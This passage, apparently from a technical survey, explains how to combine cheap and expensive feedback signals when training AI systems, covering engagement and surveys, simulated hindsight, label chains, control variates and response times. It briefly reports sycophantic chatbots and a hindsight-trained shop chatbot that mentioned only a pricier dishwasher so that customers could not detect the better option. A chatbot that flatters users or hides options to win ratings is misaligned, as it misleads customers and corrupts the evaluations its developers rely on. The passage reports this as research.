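| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The last two rows are biased in favor of the stated-preference feeds, because the researchers used those same answers to choose the tweets. The rows on anger and hostility are more informative. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preference, most of the extra anger disappeared, which suggests that the algorithm had not just been giving users the angry tweets they wanted.

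Engagement and survey answers disagree on political tweets, but the average over all tweets hides this. If Twitter had checked its algorithm against survey answers for all tweets together, engagement would have looked like a harmless substitute for the surveys.

A learner could have recognised many of the relevant tweets from their text. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 label the tweets for anger, partisanship and hostility, and its labels showed much the same effects as the readers' labels. Predicting one person's answer to one tweet is harder, and they did not attempt it. People still wanted 56% of the political tweets that the algorithm picked, so topic alone is a poor predictor of whether someone wants a particular tweet. The reader's politics also matter, since people were more tolerant of hostility aimed at the other side.

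Some reactions are also better evidence than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their stated values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with the users' stated values, with a correlation of −0.15.

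Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the reaction and the user's party. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to argue, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on replies is thin, because they made up only 6.8% of engagement and the researchers had 961 labelled reactions of all kinds. Epstein and colleagues stress that nobody has tested the proposed explanation causally. Still, a platform could use a modest number of expensive labels to learn which of its free signals deserve less weight.

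Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms met to compare their experience with surveys and similar signals. The experts agreed that many platforms train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to stay. Engagement still dominates ranking because survey answers are rare and harder to predict.

### When the careful answer is biased too

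An expensive label can still be wrong, as Milli and colleagues' results show. Their stated-preference feed was less partisan than Twitter's mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile mainly because people had rejected attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of its political tweets, almost the same as the 34% in Twitter's feed. A platform that trained on these answers could show people even more of what they already believe.

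The bias doesn't always run in that direction. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a 2023 study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group (defined by race or religion) and ranking by stated preference reduced it.

Economists have also traditionally trusted behaviour more than surveys, because survey answers may not predict what people do and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. A deliberate comparison doesn't protect people from flattery either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people preferred the sycophantic chatbot regardless of the order in which they had tried the three chatbots.

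One reply is that a developer can deal with a known bias in the target separately. Milli and colleagues subtracted half a point from any tweet hostile to the opposing side. Because the ratings were 1, 0 and −1, a hostile tweet that the user wanted still ranked above one the user was indifferent to. The penalty changed the order only among tweets with equal ratings, which were common because people had answered yes to more than 60% of all tweets. It cut attacks on the other side from 33% to 17% of political tweets without giving users fewer of the tweets they wanted.

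The penalty works, but it adds the platform's judgment that hostility towards opponents is bad to the value judgments of its users. The users had not asked for less hostility. Whether the platform's addition is legitimate depends on who should choose the target, and collecting more labels can't settle that.

The shop is an easier case because the later judgment can be checked against facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The chatbot that people rated higher in hindsight also left them better off by a measure that doesn't depend on their opinion. The Twitter users' survey responses can't be checked in this way. They are good evidence that engagement differs from what people say they want, but much weaker evidence that the stated preference is the better guide to what is good for them.

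### Are simulated consequences just another cheap label?

Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots on simulated purchases because waiting for real ones would be slow, and exposing people to bad outcomes could be unethical. A language model can simulate an outcome and rate it at very little cost, so its preferences are cheap labels by the definitions used so far, but there is no reason to assume that they match what a real customer would conclude.

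Liang and colleagues defend the simulator on the grounds that its errors differ in kind from those in immediate ratings. An immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which come partly from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore get a better rating by giving better advice or by making the customer more optimistic. If the simulator works out the consequences without seeing the conversation, its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot wrote, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by misleading the simulator. But the person or model giving the rating still sees the conversation, so the chatbot's charm may still affect the rating.

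They also prove a result about how far ahead an evaluator needs to look. Suppose the evaluator sees the consequences of two answers for N steps and chooses between them by the Bradley-Terry rule, with a factor β for how consistently they pick the better one. Let R_A and R_B be the total values of the two outcomes, γ the discount that makes later steps count for less, and r_max and r_min the largest and smallest possible reward in a single step. The chance of preferring A then lies within the range

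1 / (1 + e^−β(R_A − R_B ± ε)), where ε = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, ε is 9 × 0.9^N, or about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. In the shop a single step is enough, because the only consequence is whether the product has the feature. Advice about a career or an illness might need many more steps. The theorem limits only the error from consequences the evaluator hasn't seen yet, not errors in the simulated ones.

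The experiments offer some reassurance about those errors. When Llama-2-7B itself simulated the outcomes, PPO produced a positive benefit of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the far larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated them. The researchers also compared the larger model's preferences with those of people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish perfect agreement, because a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in twenty tries.

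Partial hindsight also doesn't reveal whether a better option was available, and a chatbot can exploit this. In one published example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a suitable one was available for $770. The customer bought the expensive one and found that it had adjustable racks, so hindsight revealed no problem. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, but a customer who never learns about the alternatives can't detect the missing 0.19. Oracle hindsight would reveal it, but requires simulating what would have happened with every option.

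The human study is the best evidence against the objection, because people who learned the true features of their product preferred the chatbot that had trained on simulated outcomes. But the purchases were pretend, and the session lasted only about five minutes. To check the simulator properly, a developer would need judgments from real customers some time after a purchase.

Later judgments can be hard to attribute to the advice, since a customer may regret a purchase for unrelated reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for finding regret in real chatbot conversations. The user must have acted and must connect the action to the AI's influence. Regret that the user blames on another adviser or on circumstances doesn't count. The criteria also exclude regret over factual errors, because they are meant to detect people who have given up their own judgment. A shop would have to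 include regret over factual errors, because it needs to catch false claims about its products.

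## A chain of increasingly expensive labels, and multi-fidelity learning

Paul Christiano's post *Semi-supervised learning from side information* (February 2016) proposed a way to learn from a series of labels, each harder to obtain than the last. In the simulated shop, these were the customer's ratings straight after the conversation, after the purchase, and after learning about the alternatives. Christiano was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, working on how people could supervise AI systems whose decisions are slow to check. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) quotes him as saying that it might take several hours to evaluate well a decision that a machine made in one second. He proposed semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones, to deal with the time that evaluation takes.

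The labels z1, z2, …, zn run from cheapest to most expensive, and zn is the target. Every item has z1, fewer have z2, and very few have zn. For a chatbot's answer, z1 might be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, z2 a reviewer's score after five minutes with the sources, and z3 the user's score after a week of following the advice.

The simple version of the algorithm trains a series of predictors, and each one after the first learns to predict the previous one's output. With three labels, the first predictor, f2, takes the answer, the thumb and the reviewer's score as input, and learns to predict the considered judgment z3 from the few answers that have one. Next, f1 takes only the answer and the thumb, and learns to predict f2's output on the larger set of reviewed answers. Finally, f0 takes only the answer and learns to predict f1's output on every answer, although hardly any of them have a considered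 judgment. The developer wants f0 because a new answer has no thumb yet.

The weakness is that errors pass down the chain. If f2 is ten points too generous to medical answers, f1 and f0 learn to be ten points too generous as well, however many thumbs the developer collects. Christiano's improved version therefore adds corrections from the dearer labels wherever they exist, and divides each correction by the probability that an item has that label. The training target for f0 becomes

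f1 + (f2 − f1)/p2 if the answer has a review + (z3 − f2)/p3 if it has a verdict

where p2 and p3 are the probabilities of having a review and a verdict. An answer without a label gets no correction from it. A correction that appears one time in ten is ten times as large, so on average it counts exactly once. The expected target is f1 + (f2 − f1) + (z3 − f2), which equals z3 whatever errors f1 and f2 contain.

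### One answer, three labels

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100. The developer sends one in ten answers, chosen at random, to a reviewer, and sends one in ten of those for a week-long verdict. So p2 is 0.1 and p3 is 0.01. For a flattering answer, f1 predicts 80, f2 predicts 60 after the review, and the user's verdict is 50.

Nine times in ten, the answer has no review and f0's target is 80. With a review but no verdict, the target is 80 − 20/0.1 = −120. With both a review and a verdict, it is −120 − 10/0.01 = −1,120. The average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.09 × (−120) + 0.01 × (−1,120) = 50, which equals the verdict. The individual targets make no sense as scores, but f0 is fitted to many similar answers, so their average is what matters.

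Reviews also reduce the variance of the target in this example. Without them, the developer would have to correct the whole 30-point error with verdicts, and the target would be 80 for 99 answers in 100 and −2,920 for the other one. Its standard deviation would be about 298 points, compared with 131 when reviews are available. To bring the standard error down to 5 points, f0 would need about 3,560 similar answers without reviews and about 680 with them. Reviews help because they correct 20 of the 30 points with a multiplier of ten, so only the last 10 points are multiplied by a hundred.

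### Can an intermediate signal do harm?

Christiano argued that intermediate signals can only help. This is true with unlimited data, because a learner can discover that a signal is useless and ignore it. With a limited budget, it is true only if several conditions are met.

The developer has to select items for the more expensive label at random. The probability of selection can differ between items, as long as the developer records it and it is never zero. If verdicts instead come from users who choose to write back, the people whose plans went wrong may write most often. The verdicts received might then average 30 when the average over all users would be 50, and the corrections would pull f0 towards 30. Collecting more verdicts in the same way would not fix this bias.

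*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) analysed a two-label version of the improved algorithm. The usual method, self-training, fits a model to a mixture of true labels and another model's predictions. If those predictions are biased and make up most of the data, the bias never goes away. Zhu and colleagues changed the weights so that the true labels correct the average error of the predictions. When the predictions are perfect, every item counts as if it had a true label, and when they are bad, the corrections stop them from biasing the result. The basic method requires the labelled and unlabelled items to come from the same distribution.

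But a bad predictor still adds noise. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error includes the variance of the predictions. Suppose a developer is estimating an average and has plenty of cheap predictions that are unrelated to the expensive labels but vary just as much. Using these predictions doubles the variance of the estimate, so the developer would need twice as many expensive labels to make up for it.

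The same can happen in the chain. If the flattering answer impresses the reviewer and f2 predicts 100 instead of 60, the average target is still 50, but its standard deviation rises to 483 points. The developer would have done better without reviews of such answers.

The rarer a label is, the more noise any remaining error adds. A correction of size e that appears with probability p adds a standard deviation of e × √(1/p − 1), which is 3 times the error at a probability of one in ten, about 10 times at one in a hundred and about 32 times at one in a thousand. The factor 1/p − 1 also appears in Vishwanath, Alhussein and Wellner's (2026) variance formula for monitoring medical AI, where the expensive label is a clinician's review of a patient's chart.

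Finally, the corrections should come from labels that the predictor has not trained on. If f2 has partly memorised the verdicts, its errors on those answers will be smaller than its errors on new ones, and the corrections will be too small. Zhu and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by assuming that the predictor was trained on other data. A developer with few verdicts can train on half of them, compute the corrections from the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

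A good cheap source can save considerably on expensive labels. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) tuned five settings of an automated car's driving style to one passenger's taste. The expensive label was the passenger's choice between two drives, and the cheap one was a numerical score for how closely a simulated drive resembled those of a range of human drivers. After 100 cheap evaluations, the system was already as good as one that had learned only from 10 to 15 of the passenger's choices.

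They tried two ways of combining the sources. One resembles Christiano's chain, modelling the passenger's taste as the cheap score plus a learned correction. The other treats the two sources as equals and infers their relationship from the data. The chain-like model gave more consistent results, probably because there was too little data to learn the relationship from scratch. However, there were only five trials, and the cheap score was likely to be a good guide because the passenger was a model fitted to one driver's trajectories.

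### How many cheap labels to buy

The control variate from the 10,000-unit example lets the developer give cheap labels less weight when they predict expensive ones poorly. If the two are unrelated, the best weight α is zero and the cheap labels don't affect the estimate. So Christiano's claim holds exactly if cheap labels are free and the developer knows the best α.

If cheap labels cost money, every purchase reduces the number of expensive ones. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, derive the best split, following a 2016 result by Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger. Suppose the developer buys E expensive labels and C cheap ones, and the items with expensive labels have cheap ones too. With the best α, the variance of the estimated average is

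Var(X) × [(1 − ρ²)/E + ρ²/C]

where Var(X) is the variance of the expensive labels and ρ is their correlation with the cheap ones. The first term is the part of the variation that cheap labels can't predict, and only more expensive labels reduce it. The second is the part they can predict, and more cheap labels reduce it. At the best split, one more unit of money would lower the variance equally whichever label it bought. This gives

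cheap labels per expensive label = √(cost ratio × ρ²/(1 − ρ²))

With the earlier budget of 10,000 units and cost ratio of 100, the rule gives these purchases. The last two columns compare their variance with the variance from spending the whole budget on expensive labels.

| Correlation | Cheap labels per expensive one | Expensive labels bought | Cheap labels bought | Variance left | Variance left if cheap labels were free |
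|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 | 83 | 1,711 | 28% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 91 | 893 | 61% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 97 | 305 | 97% | 91% |

Even when the correlation between cheap and expensive labels is 0.9, about 83% of the money goes to expensive labels. At a correlation of 0.3, cheap labels are hardly worth collecting.

Making a cheap label more accurate usually helps more than making it cheaper. If reactions have a correlation of 0.7 with considered judgments, making reactions a hundred times cheaper would reduce the remaining variance from 61% to 52%. Raising the correlation to 0.9 at the original price would reduce it from 61% to 28%. A developer might therefore do better to ask people a more specific quick question than to collect more thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

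The developer should buy no cheap labels if their correlation with the expensive ones is below 2√R/(R + 1), where R is the cost ratio. This break-even point is about 0.20 at a ratio of 100 and 0.57 at a ratio of 10. It would be about 0.46 in the 2018 Fermi task, where the slow answer took up to 17 times as long as the fast one. The developer has to check the break-even point separately, because at a ratio of 100 the square-root rule gives more cheap labels than expensive ones for any correlation above 0.10, including those between 0.10 and 0.20, where the developer should buy none.

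The developer also has to estimate the correlation. With 90 pairs of labels and an estimated correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could easily be on either side of the break-even point. A wrong choice matters little in that range, because the best possible saving is a few percent.

A constant bias doesn't affect any of these figures, because it leaves the correlation unchanged. A bias that varies between items, such as one that appears only on personal questions, lowers the correlation.

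### More than two prices

Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) extended the calculation to any number of sources in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*. One estimator they consider is a chain like Christiano's, applied to an average. It uses many cheap ratings to estimate the average of a more expensive rating, then corrects that estimate with a few of the most expensive labels. Their own method allows for every combination of raters that a developer could apply to the same item, rather than assuming a chain, and uses the prices and correlations to work out how many items should get each combination. If the correlations are known, no other method with the same budget has a lower worst-case error.

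One test was to estimate the share of people who preferred one chatbot to another on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers. The cheap raters were two of Google's language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro's ratings correlated with people's choices no better than Flash's did, so using Pro as the only cheap rater was never the best option. The method relied on Flash when the budget was small and used both models when it was large.

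An intermediate label can therefore waste money even when it does no statistical harm. Christiano's chain orders labels by price, so a developer should check that the more expensive ones are more informative before paying for them.

In another test, one model judged whether mathematical solutions were correct after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made its ratings correlate better with the truth, but did not generally make them less biased. The longer reasoning was worth using at larger budgets because it reduced noise, while the true labels were used to correct the bias.

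The method learned the correlations from 250 items that had every label. In a third test, on the accuracy of biographies, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time at large budgets. This shortfall did not occur when the number of fully labelled items grew with the budget. Buying only more cheap ratings eventually makes an estimate look slightly more certain than it is.

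### Training a policy with a cheap twin

Liu and colleagues used control variates to train a policy. Policy gradient methods run a policy many times and use the results to estimate which small change to its parameters would raise the average reward. With few runs, that estimate can be too noisy to learn from. Their expensive runs came from a real robot or a detailed simulator, and their cheap ones from a cruder simulator. No people rated anything, so the experiments test how to combine two sources of different quality but provide no direct evidence about human judgment.

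For each expensive run, the crude simulator produces a twin that starts in the same state and uses the same random numbers to choose actions. If X is the quantity that PPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the shop, would normally improve, the new objective is the average over expensive runs of

X(expensive run) + c × [X(cheap twin) − average X over many separate cheap runs]

The coefficient c plays the role of −α. If the twins did unusually well by chance, the expensive runs probably did too, and the second term corrects for this. In the ideal case that term averages zero, so the policy gains nothing from exploiting mistakes in the crude simulator. Pooling, by contrast, rewards the policy for doing well in either source.

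In practice, the two simulators have different physics, so twins drift apart and their correlation falls. To limit this, Liu and colleagues restart each twin every few steps from the expensive run's current state. The separate cheap runs continue freely, so their average may differ from the twins', which can introduce a bias. Restarting those runs too would remove the bias but make some of the variance impossible to reduce, so Liu and colleagues accepted the possible bias.

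Before applying the correction, the algorithm checks that the correlation is distinguishable from zero at a 90% confidence level and that the corrected values vary less than the uncorrected ones. If either check fails, it sets c to zero and uses only the expensive data for the update.

One version of the algorithm also sets the number of runs of each kind. It re-estimates the correlation before every round, because the correlation changes as the policy does, and applies the square-root rule to that round's budget. If the rule gives no more cheap runs than expensive ones, the algorithm collects only twins. It then learns from the expensive runs but can still detect if the cheap source becomes useful again.

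The main tests covered four walking tasks, in which a humanoid and a four-legged robot each walked on flat and rough ground, with four budgets per task. For the four-legged robot, the crude simulator was a good guide, and a policy trained only on cheap data did as well as the best methods. Pooling the two sources produced some of the largest gains there. For the humanoid, the crude simulator was a poor guide, and pooling was either worse than using expensive data alone or not distinguishably better.

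The control variate with a fixed mix of runs beat expensive data alone in 14 of the 16 settings and was statistically indistinguishable from it in the other two. The version that chose its own mix, at an assumed cost ratio of 10, did better in all 16. When the cheap source was good, the control variate gained less than pooling, so a developer who already knows that reactions are reliable would give up some improvement by using it. A developer who doesn't know has good reason to prefer it, because pooling failed when the cheap source was poor. That failure also fits Banerjee and colleagues' disappointing results from pooling synthetic and human preferences.

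The gains were largest where expensive data was scarcest. For the humanoid on rough ground, ordinary training failed almost completely with 1/128 or less of the usual amount of expensive data. At the three smallest budgets, the control variate matched or beat ordinary training with 16 times as much expensive data. Reducing the variance by a factor of 16 would take a correlation of about 0.97. But walking need not improve in proportion to the reduction in variance, because a modest reduction may be enough to keep training from collapsing.

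A real robot arm then learned to pick up a cube, with four real attempts per update. Its success rate rose from 40% to 91.7% with the control variate, compared with 55% for training on real attempts alone. Each method had only three training runs, but the worst run with the control variate (90%) still did better than the best run without it (70%).

The correlation for the arm also depended on the unit of comparison. It was only about 0.17 between individual time steps, because the simulated arm tended to grasp the cube earlier than the real one, but about 0.6 between whole attempts. Thumbs on single messages might similarly predict little about the verdict on a conversation until the developer adds them up.

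When Liu and colleagues removed the checks in the humanoid experiments, the cheap data increased the variance in most rounds, sometimes more than a thousandfold. Removing only the checks or only the frequent re-estimation of c did limited damage, but removing both made learning collapse at one budget. So cheap signals can do serious harm if a developer applies the correction without checking whether it works.

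With chatbots, the twin would be easier to produce, because people can give both a reaction and a considered judgment on the same answer. The average reaction would be harder to keep up to date, because it has to reflect the answers the current policy produces.

### Choosing between questions of different prices

A developer can also ask the same person different kinds of question. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) studies a program that searches for a good design for someone whose priorities are unknown. The person can either choose between designs A and B or make an indifference adjustment, which means stating how much one feature of B would have to change to make it as good as A. The choice has only two possible answers, whereas the adjustment yields a number that shows how the person trades one feature against another.

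Burnat counted the comparison as 1 unit of a 500-unit budget, the adjustment as 1.15, and a test of a new design as 5. The figure for the adjustment came from a study of 83 roofing professionals, which found that adjustments took only about 15% more time and effort. The program keeps 2,048 guesses about the person's priorities. For each possible question, it simulates the likely answers, calculates how much they would narrow down the guesses, and divides by the number of units the question uses. It therefore chooses an adjustment over a comparison only if the adjustment's expected information is more than 1.15 times the comparison's.

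Adjustments made up 20% of the questions on an easy test problem and 35% on the hardest one. On the easy problem, their share fell from 23% to 10% when Burnat increased the amount of budget each adjustment used from 1 to 3 times that of a comparison. On the hardest problem, the final design fell short of the best possible one by 2.82 on average, compared with 3.90 with programs limited to one kind of question.

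This is weak evidence that mixing questions was what helped. There were five runs per method, with standard deviations of about 1.4, and the people were simulated. The single-question programs also picked designs to compare at random, while QUIVER picked those on which its guesses differed most. The single-question programs asked 347 to 400 questions, compared with QUIVER's 36, so they had much less money left for testing designs. The best mix also seems to depend on the set-up, because in a separate experiment on the easy problem, adjustments made up 62% of the questions.

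*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) uses the same principle to choose among simulators. If no simulator offers enough information per unit of cost, the algorithm uses the most accurate one regardless of cost. The threshold is 1/√(remaining budget), so it rises as the budget runs out. In a simulated running task whose cheap versions had the wrong gravity, the algorithm did better than always using the cheapest or the most accurate simulator. It also beat splitting the budget equally, though only narrowly when the budget was large. The proof that the algorithm eventually performs well assumes a form of Christiano's claim, that extra cheap data never makes the result worse.

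Both methods calculate information from a model of how the answers arise. In Burnat's model, people's answers are noisy but unbiased. If quick comparisons favoured flattery, the program would still treat each one as information about what the person wants, and would become more confident in the wrong priorities as it collected more of them.

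## Signals available only during training

Biased reactions can do less harm if considered judgments remain the target and reactions only help a model learn to predict those judgments. As in Christiano's chain, the finished model has to work from the answer alone. In 2009, Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced learning with privileged information, a general framework for using information that is available during training but not afterwards. Here, that information might include a rater's first thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the seconds they took to choose between two answers, or the time they spent reading.

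### Modelling how hard each example is

Vapnik's method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on either side. Suppose the classes are answers that hold up when checked and answers that don't. Some answers will fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, so each training example i has a slack ξ_i, which measures how far it violates the margin. An ordinary support vector machine must estimate a separate slack for every example from the same labels it uses to place the boundary.

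SVM+ calculates the slack from the privileged information instead:

ξ_i = w* · φ*(x*_i) + b*

Here x*_i is the privileged information about example i, φ* turns it into a list of features, and the algorithm learns w* and b* along with the boundary. If raters hesitate over borderline answers, SVM+ can learn that long hesitation goes with large slack. It will then allow errors on those answers rather than shift the boundary to fit them. After training, the developer discards the slack formula and keeps the boundary, which depends only on the answer.

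If the privileged information reveals the true slacks, the theoretical limit on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples, rather than 1/√n. Reducing the limit to a tenth then takes 10 times as many examples instead of 100 times as many. But Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* that a real source is unlikely to reveal the true slacks, and that the proof does not extend beyond this family of algorithms.

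### Training a student from a better-informed teacher

Distillation works with any kind of model. The developer first trains a teacher, which takes both the answer and the reaction as input, to predict considered judgments on the few answers that have one. The teacher then predicts a judgment for every answer with a reaction, including the many that nobody has evaluated carefully. Finally, the developer trains a student, which takes only the answer, to minimise

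α × (error against considered judgments) + (1 − α) × (error against the teacher's predictions)

where α sets the balance between the two.

Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, analysed why this helps in a linear model. Some of the variation in considered judgments can't be predicted from the answer, and the reaction accounts for part of it. That part is still noise to the student, which can average it out over all the answers that have a reaction. Only the remaining noise has to be averaged out over the few answers that have a considered judgment.

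Suppose the student has to learn weights for ten features of an answer from 100 considered judgments, and reactions explain half of the variation that those features don't. If the developer has reactions to another 1,000 answers, the squared error in the student's weights is about 45% lower than with direct training, according to Yang and colleagues' formula. Without the extra 1,000 answers, the error is slightly higher than with direct training, as Provodin and colleagues also showed. Reactions therefore help most when a developer has many more of them than considered judgments, as is usual with a labelling budget.

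Yang and colleagues tested distillation on search logs from Amazon. The student had to predict, from a query and a product's title, whether the customer would buy the product. Clicks, additions to the shopping cart and the product's position on the page were privileged information. The figures below measure how well each model ordered its top eight results, relative to a model trained without distillation.

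| Privileged information | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Added to cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |
| Three teachers, one for each signal | | 1.112 |

The first row matters because that student also learned from the unlabelled searches. Distillation alone gave it a gain of 2.8%, and clicks raised the gain to 8.2%. Substituting clicks for purchases gave 4.3%, while training first on clicks and then on purchases gave 7.7%. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without a teacher, provided that training on the expensive label comes last.

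Cart additions predict purchases better than clicks do, and they produced the best single teacher but a slightly worse student. The differences between the students are small, and Yang and colleagues give no error bars. They found the same pattern on public data when they varied how well an artificial signal predicted the label. If the privileged signal is identical to the label, the teacher copies the label, noise included, and the student learns nothing it couldn't have learned from the label itself.

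Too many privileged features can also hurt the student, because the teacher has to estimate a weight for each one from the same few expensive labels. In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, the last of ten privileged features explained less than half a percent of the remaining variation, and the student did better when the teacher used fewer than all ten.

The teacher also needs the item itself as input. When Yang and colleagues gave the teacher only the privileged features, the student did worse on two of three public datasets than a model trained without a teacher, by 5% and 15%. When the teacher had both kinds of input, the student did better than that model on all three, by 4% to 10%.

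### Signals between the item and the outcome

*Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2021) studies signals that arrive after a prediction is due but before the final outcome. For example, a doctor might want to use today's tests to predict a patient's condition in four years, drawing on past patients whose records include yearly check-ups in between. A reaction similarly comes between a chatbot's answer and the considered judgment.

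With one intermediate signal, their estimator has two stages. The first fits a linear model that predicts the reaction from the answer's features, and the second fits a linear model that predicts the considered judgment from the reaction. For a new answer, the developer runs the two in sequence:

predicted judgment = β × (A × answer)

where A holds the weights from the first stage and β those from the second. With more intermediate signals, each stage predicts the next signal in the series. Direct learning would fit a single model from the answer to the judgment and ignore the reactions.

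Karlsson and colleagues proved that the staged estimator is unbiased and, on average, at least as accurate as direct linear regression if three conditions hold. Each signal must depend linearly on the previous one, and the noise must follow a bell curve with equal variance in every direction. The third and most demanding condition, called the Markov property, is that the answer must contain no further information about the considered judgment once the reaction is known.

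The saving can be large. Suppose a feature of the answer correlates at 0.5 with the reaction, the reaction correlates at 0.7 with the considered judgment, and all three conditions hold. In large samples, the two-stage estimate then has 56% of the variance of the direct one, so 56 answers with the two-stage method are as useful as 100 with the direct method. The saving comes from the second stage, which uses all the differences between reactions, including those unrelated to the feature. If either stage has no noise, the two methods give the same result.

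Reactions that favour flattery violate the Markov property. Suppose flattery raises the reaction by 10 points but lowers the considered judgment by 5. If judgments rise on average by half a point for every point of reaction, the two-stage estimator predicts that flattery raises the judgment by 5 points. The simulated shop had the same problem, because two customers could be equally satisfied after the conversation even though only one had been told the truth. Christiano's chain doesn't need the Markov property, because its predictors receive the answer as well as the thumb and can learn to give less weight to a thumbs-up for flattery.

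Karlsson and colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails. In simulated data, they let the starting measurements affect the outcome directly as well as through the intermediate signals. The staged estimator still matched direct regression when the direct effect was small, but its predictions got worse as the effect grew.

Karlsson and colleagues then forecast air pollution in five Chinese cities, using the hourly measurements between the starting time and the forecast time as privileged information. With 200 training examples and a six-hour forecast, the staged method explained more of the variation than direct regression in four cities (for example, 62% compared with 58% in Shanghai) and did equally well in the fifth. But its 24-hour forecasts were consistently worse than those of direct regression, and using more of the intermediate measurements didn't help. They suggest that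 small errors in the hourly model compounded over the longer series.

The method did better on medical data. It improved predictions of Alzheimer's disease four years ahead and of the progress of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with the largest gains when there were few patients. For myeloma, the method needed separate models for the check-ups, because a version that assumed the same change between every pair of check-ups did no better than direct learning.

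A developer who doesn't know whether the conditions hold can combine the two estimates:

combined weights = λ × direct weights + (1 − λ) × staged weights

Karlsson and colleagues showed that distillation with the staged model as teacher produces exactly this mixture. With the best λ, the mixture is never worse than either estimate alone. They chose λ on separate validation data, and the mixture gave the best 12-hour pollution forecasts. For a chatbot, the validation data would have to consist of considered judgments, because validating on reactions would favour the staged estimate for the wrong reason.

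### What a quick choice reveals

Response times are another kind of privileged information, and a website can record them at almost no cost. A choice between two answers shows which one the rater prefers but not by how much. If nearly everyone prefers A to B and C to D, it is hard to tell from the choices alone which preference is stronger.

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain the connection between how quickly someone chooses and how strong their preference is. Someone comparing two answers gathers noisy evidence, and the running total drifts towards the answer they prefer at a rate of u per second, where u is the difference in value between the two answers. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold, +a for one answer or −a for the other. The larger the difference in value, the sooner this usually happens.

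If the choice counts as +1 or −1, the model implies that

average choice / average decision time = u / a

Decision time excludes the time spent reading the answers. Without the times, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this ratio to estimate people's preferences. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, developed a version for reward models and derived its accuracy. The table below applies their formulas with a threshold of 1. The last column shows how many choices without response times are as informative, in large samples, as one choice with its response time.

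| Difference in value (u) | Share choosing the better answer | Average decision time | Choices without times that equal one with a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Between the last two rows, the share of people choosing the better answer barely changes, but the average decision time falls by almost a third. Response times therefore add the most information when preferences are strong and almost none when people are undecided.

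The table assumes the drift-diffusion model is correct. Li and colleagues fitted it to people's choices and response times in three existing datasets, and simulated a program that had to find each person's favourite option within a fixed total time. Using response times reduced errors in all three datasets. It also worked better than concentrating on close comparisons, partly because people take longer to answer those. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on about 500,000 pairs of generated images and found it beat training on choices alone, but they simulated both the choices and the response times. They also designed their training objective so that small errors in estimating the average response time have little effect on the reward model.

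Annotators read at different speeds and some are more cautious than others, so a slow answer from one person may express a stronger preference than a quick answer from another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by the same annotator. It ranks the choices in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a larger score difference between the two responses when the choice was faster. The method uses only the order of the times, so one very long pause can't distort the result.

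In simulations, this needed 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. A method that assumed a fixed formula linking time to strength, and didn't allow for differences in speed, did worse than one that ignored the times.

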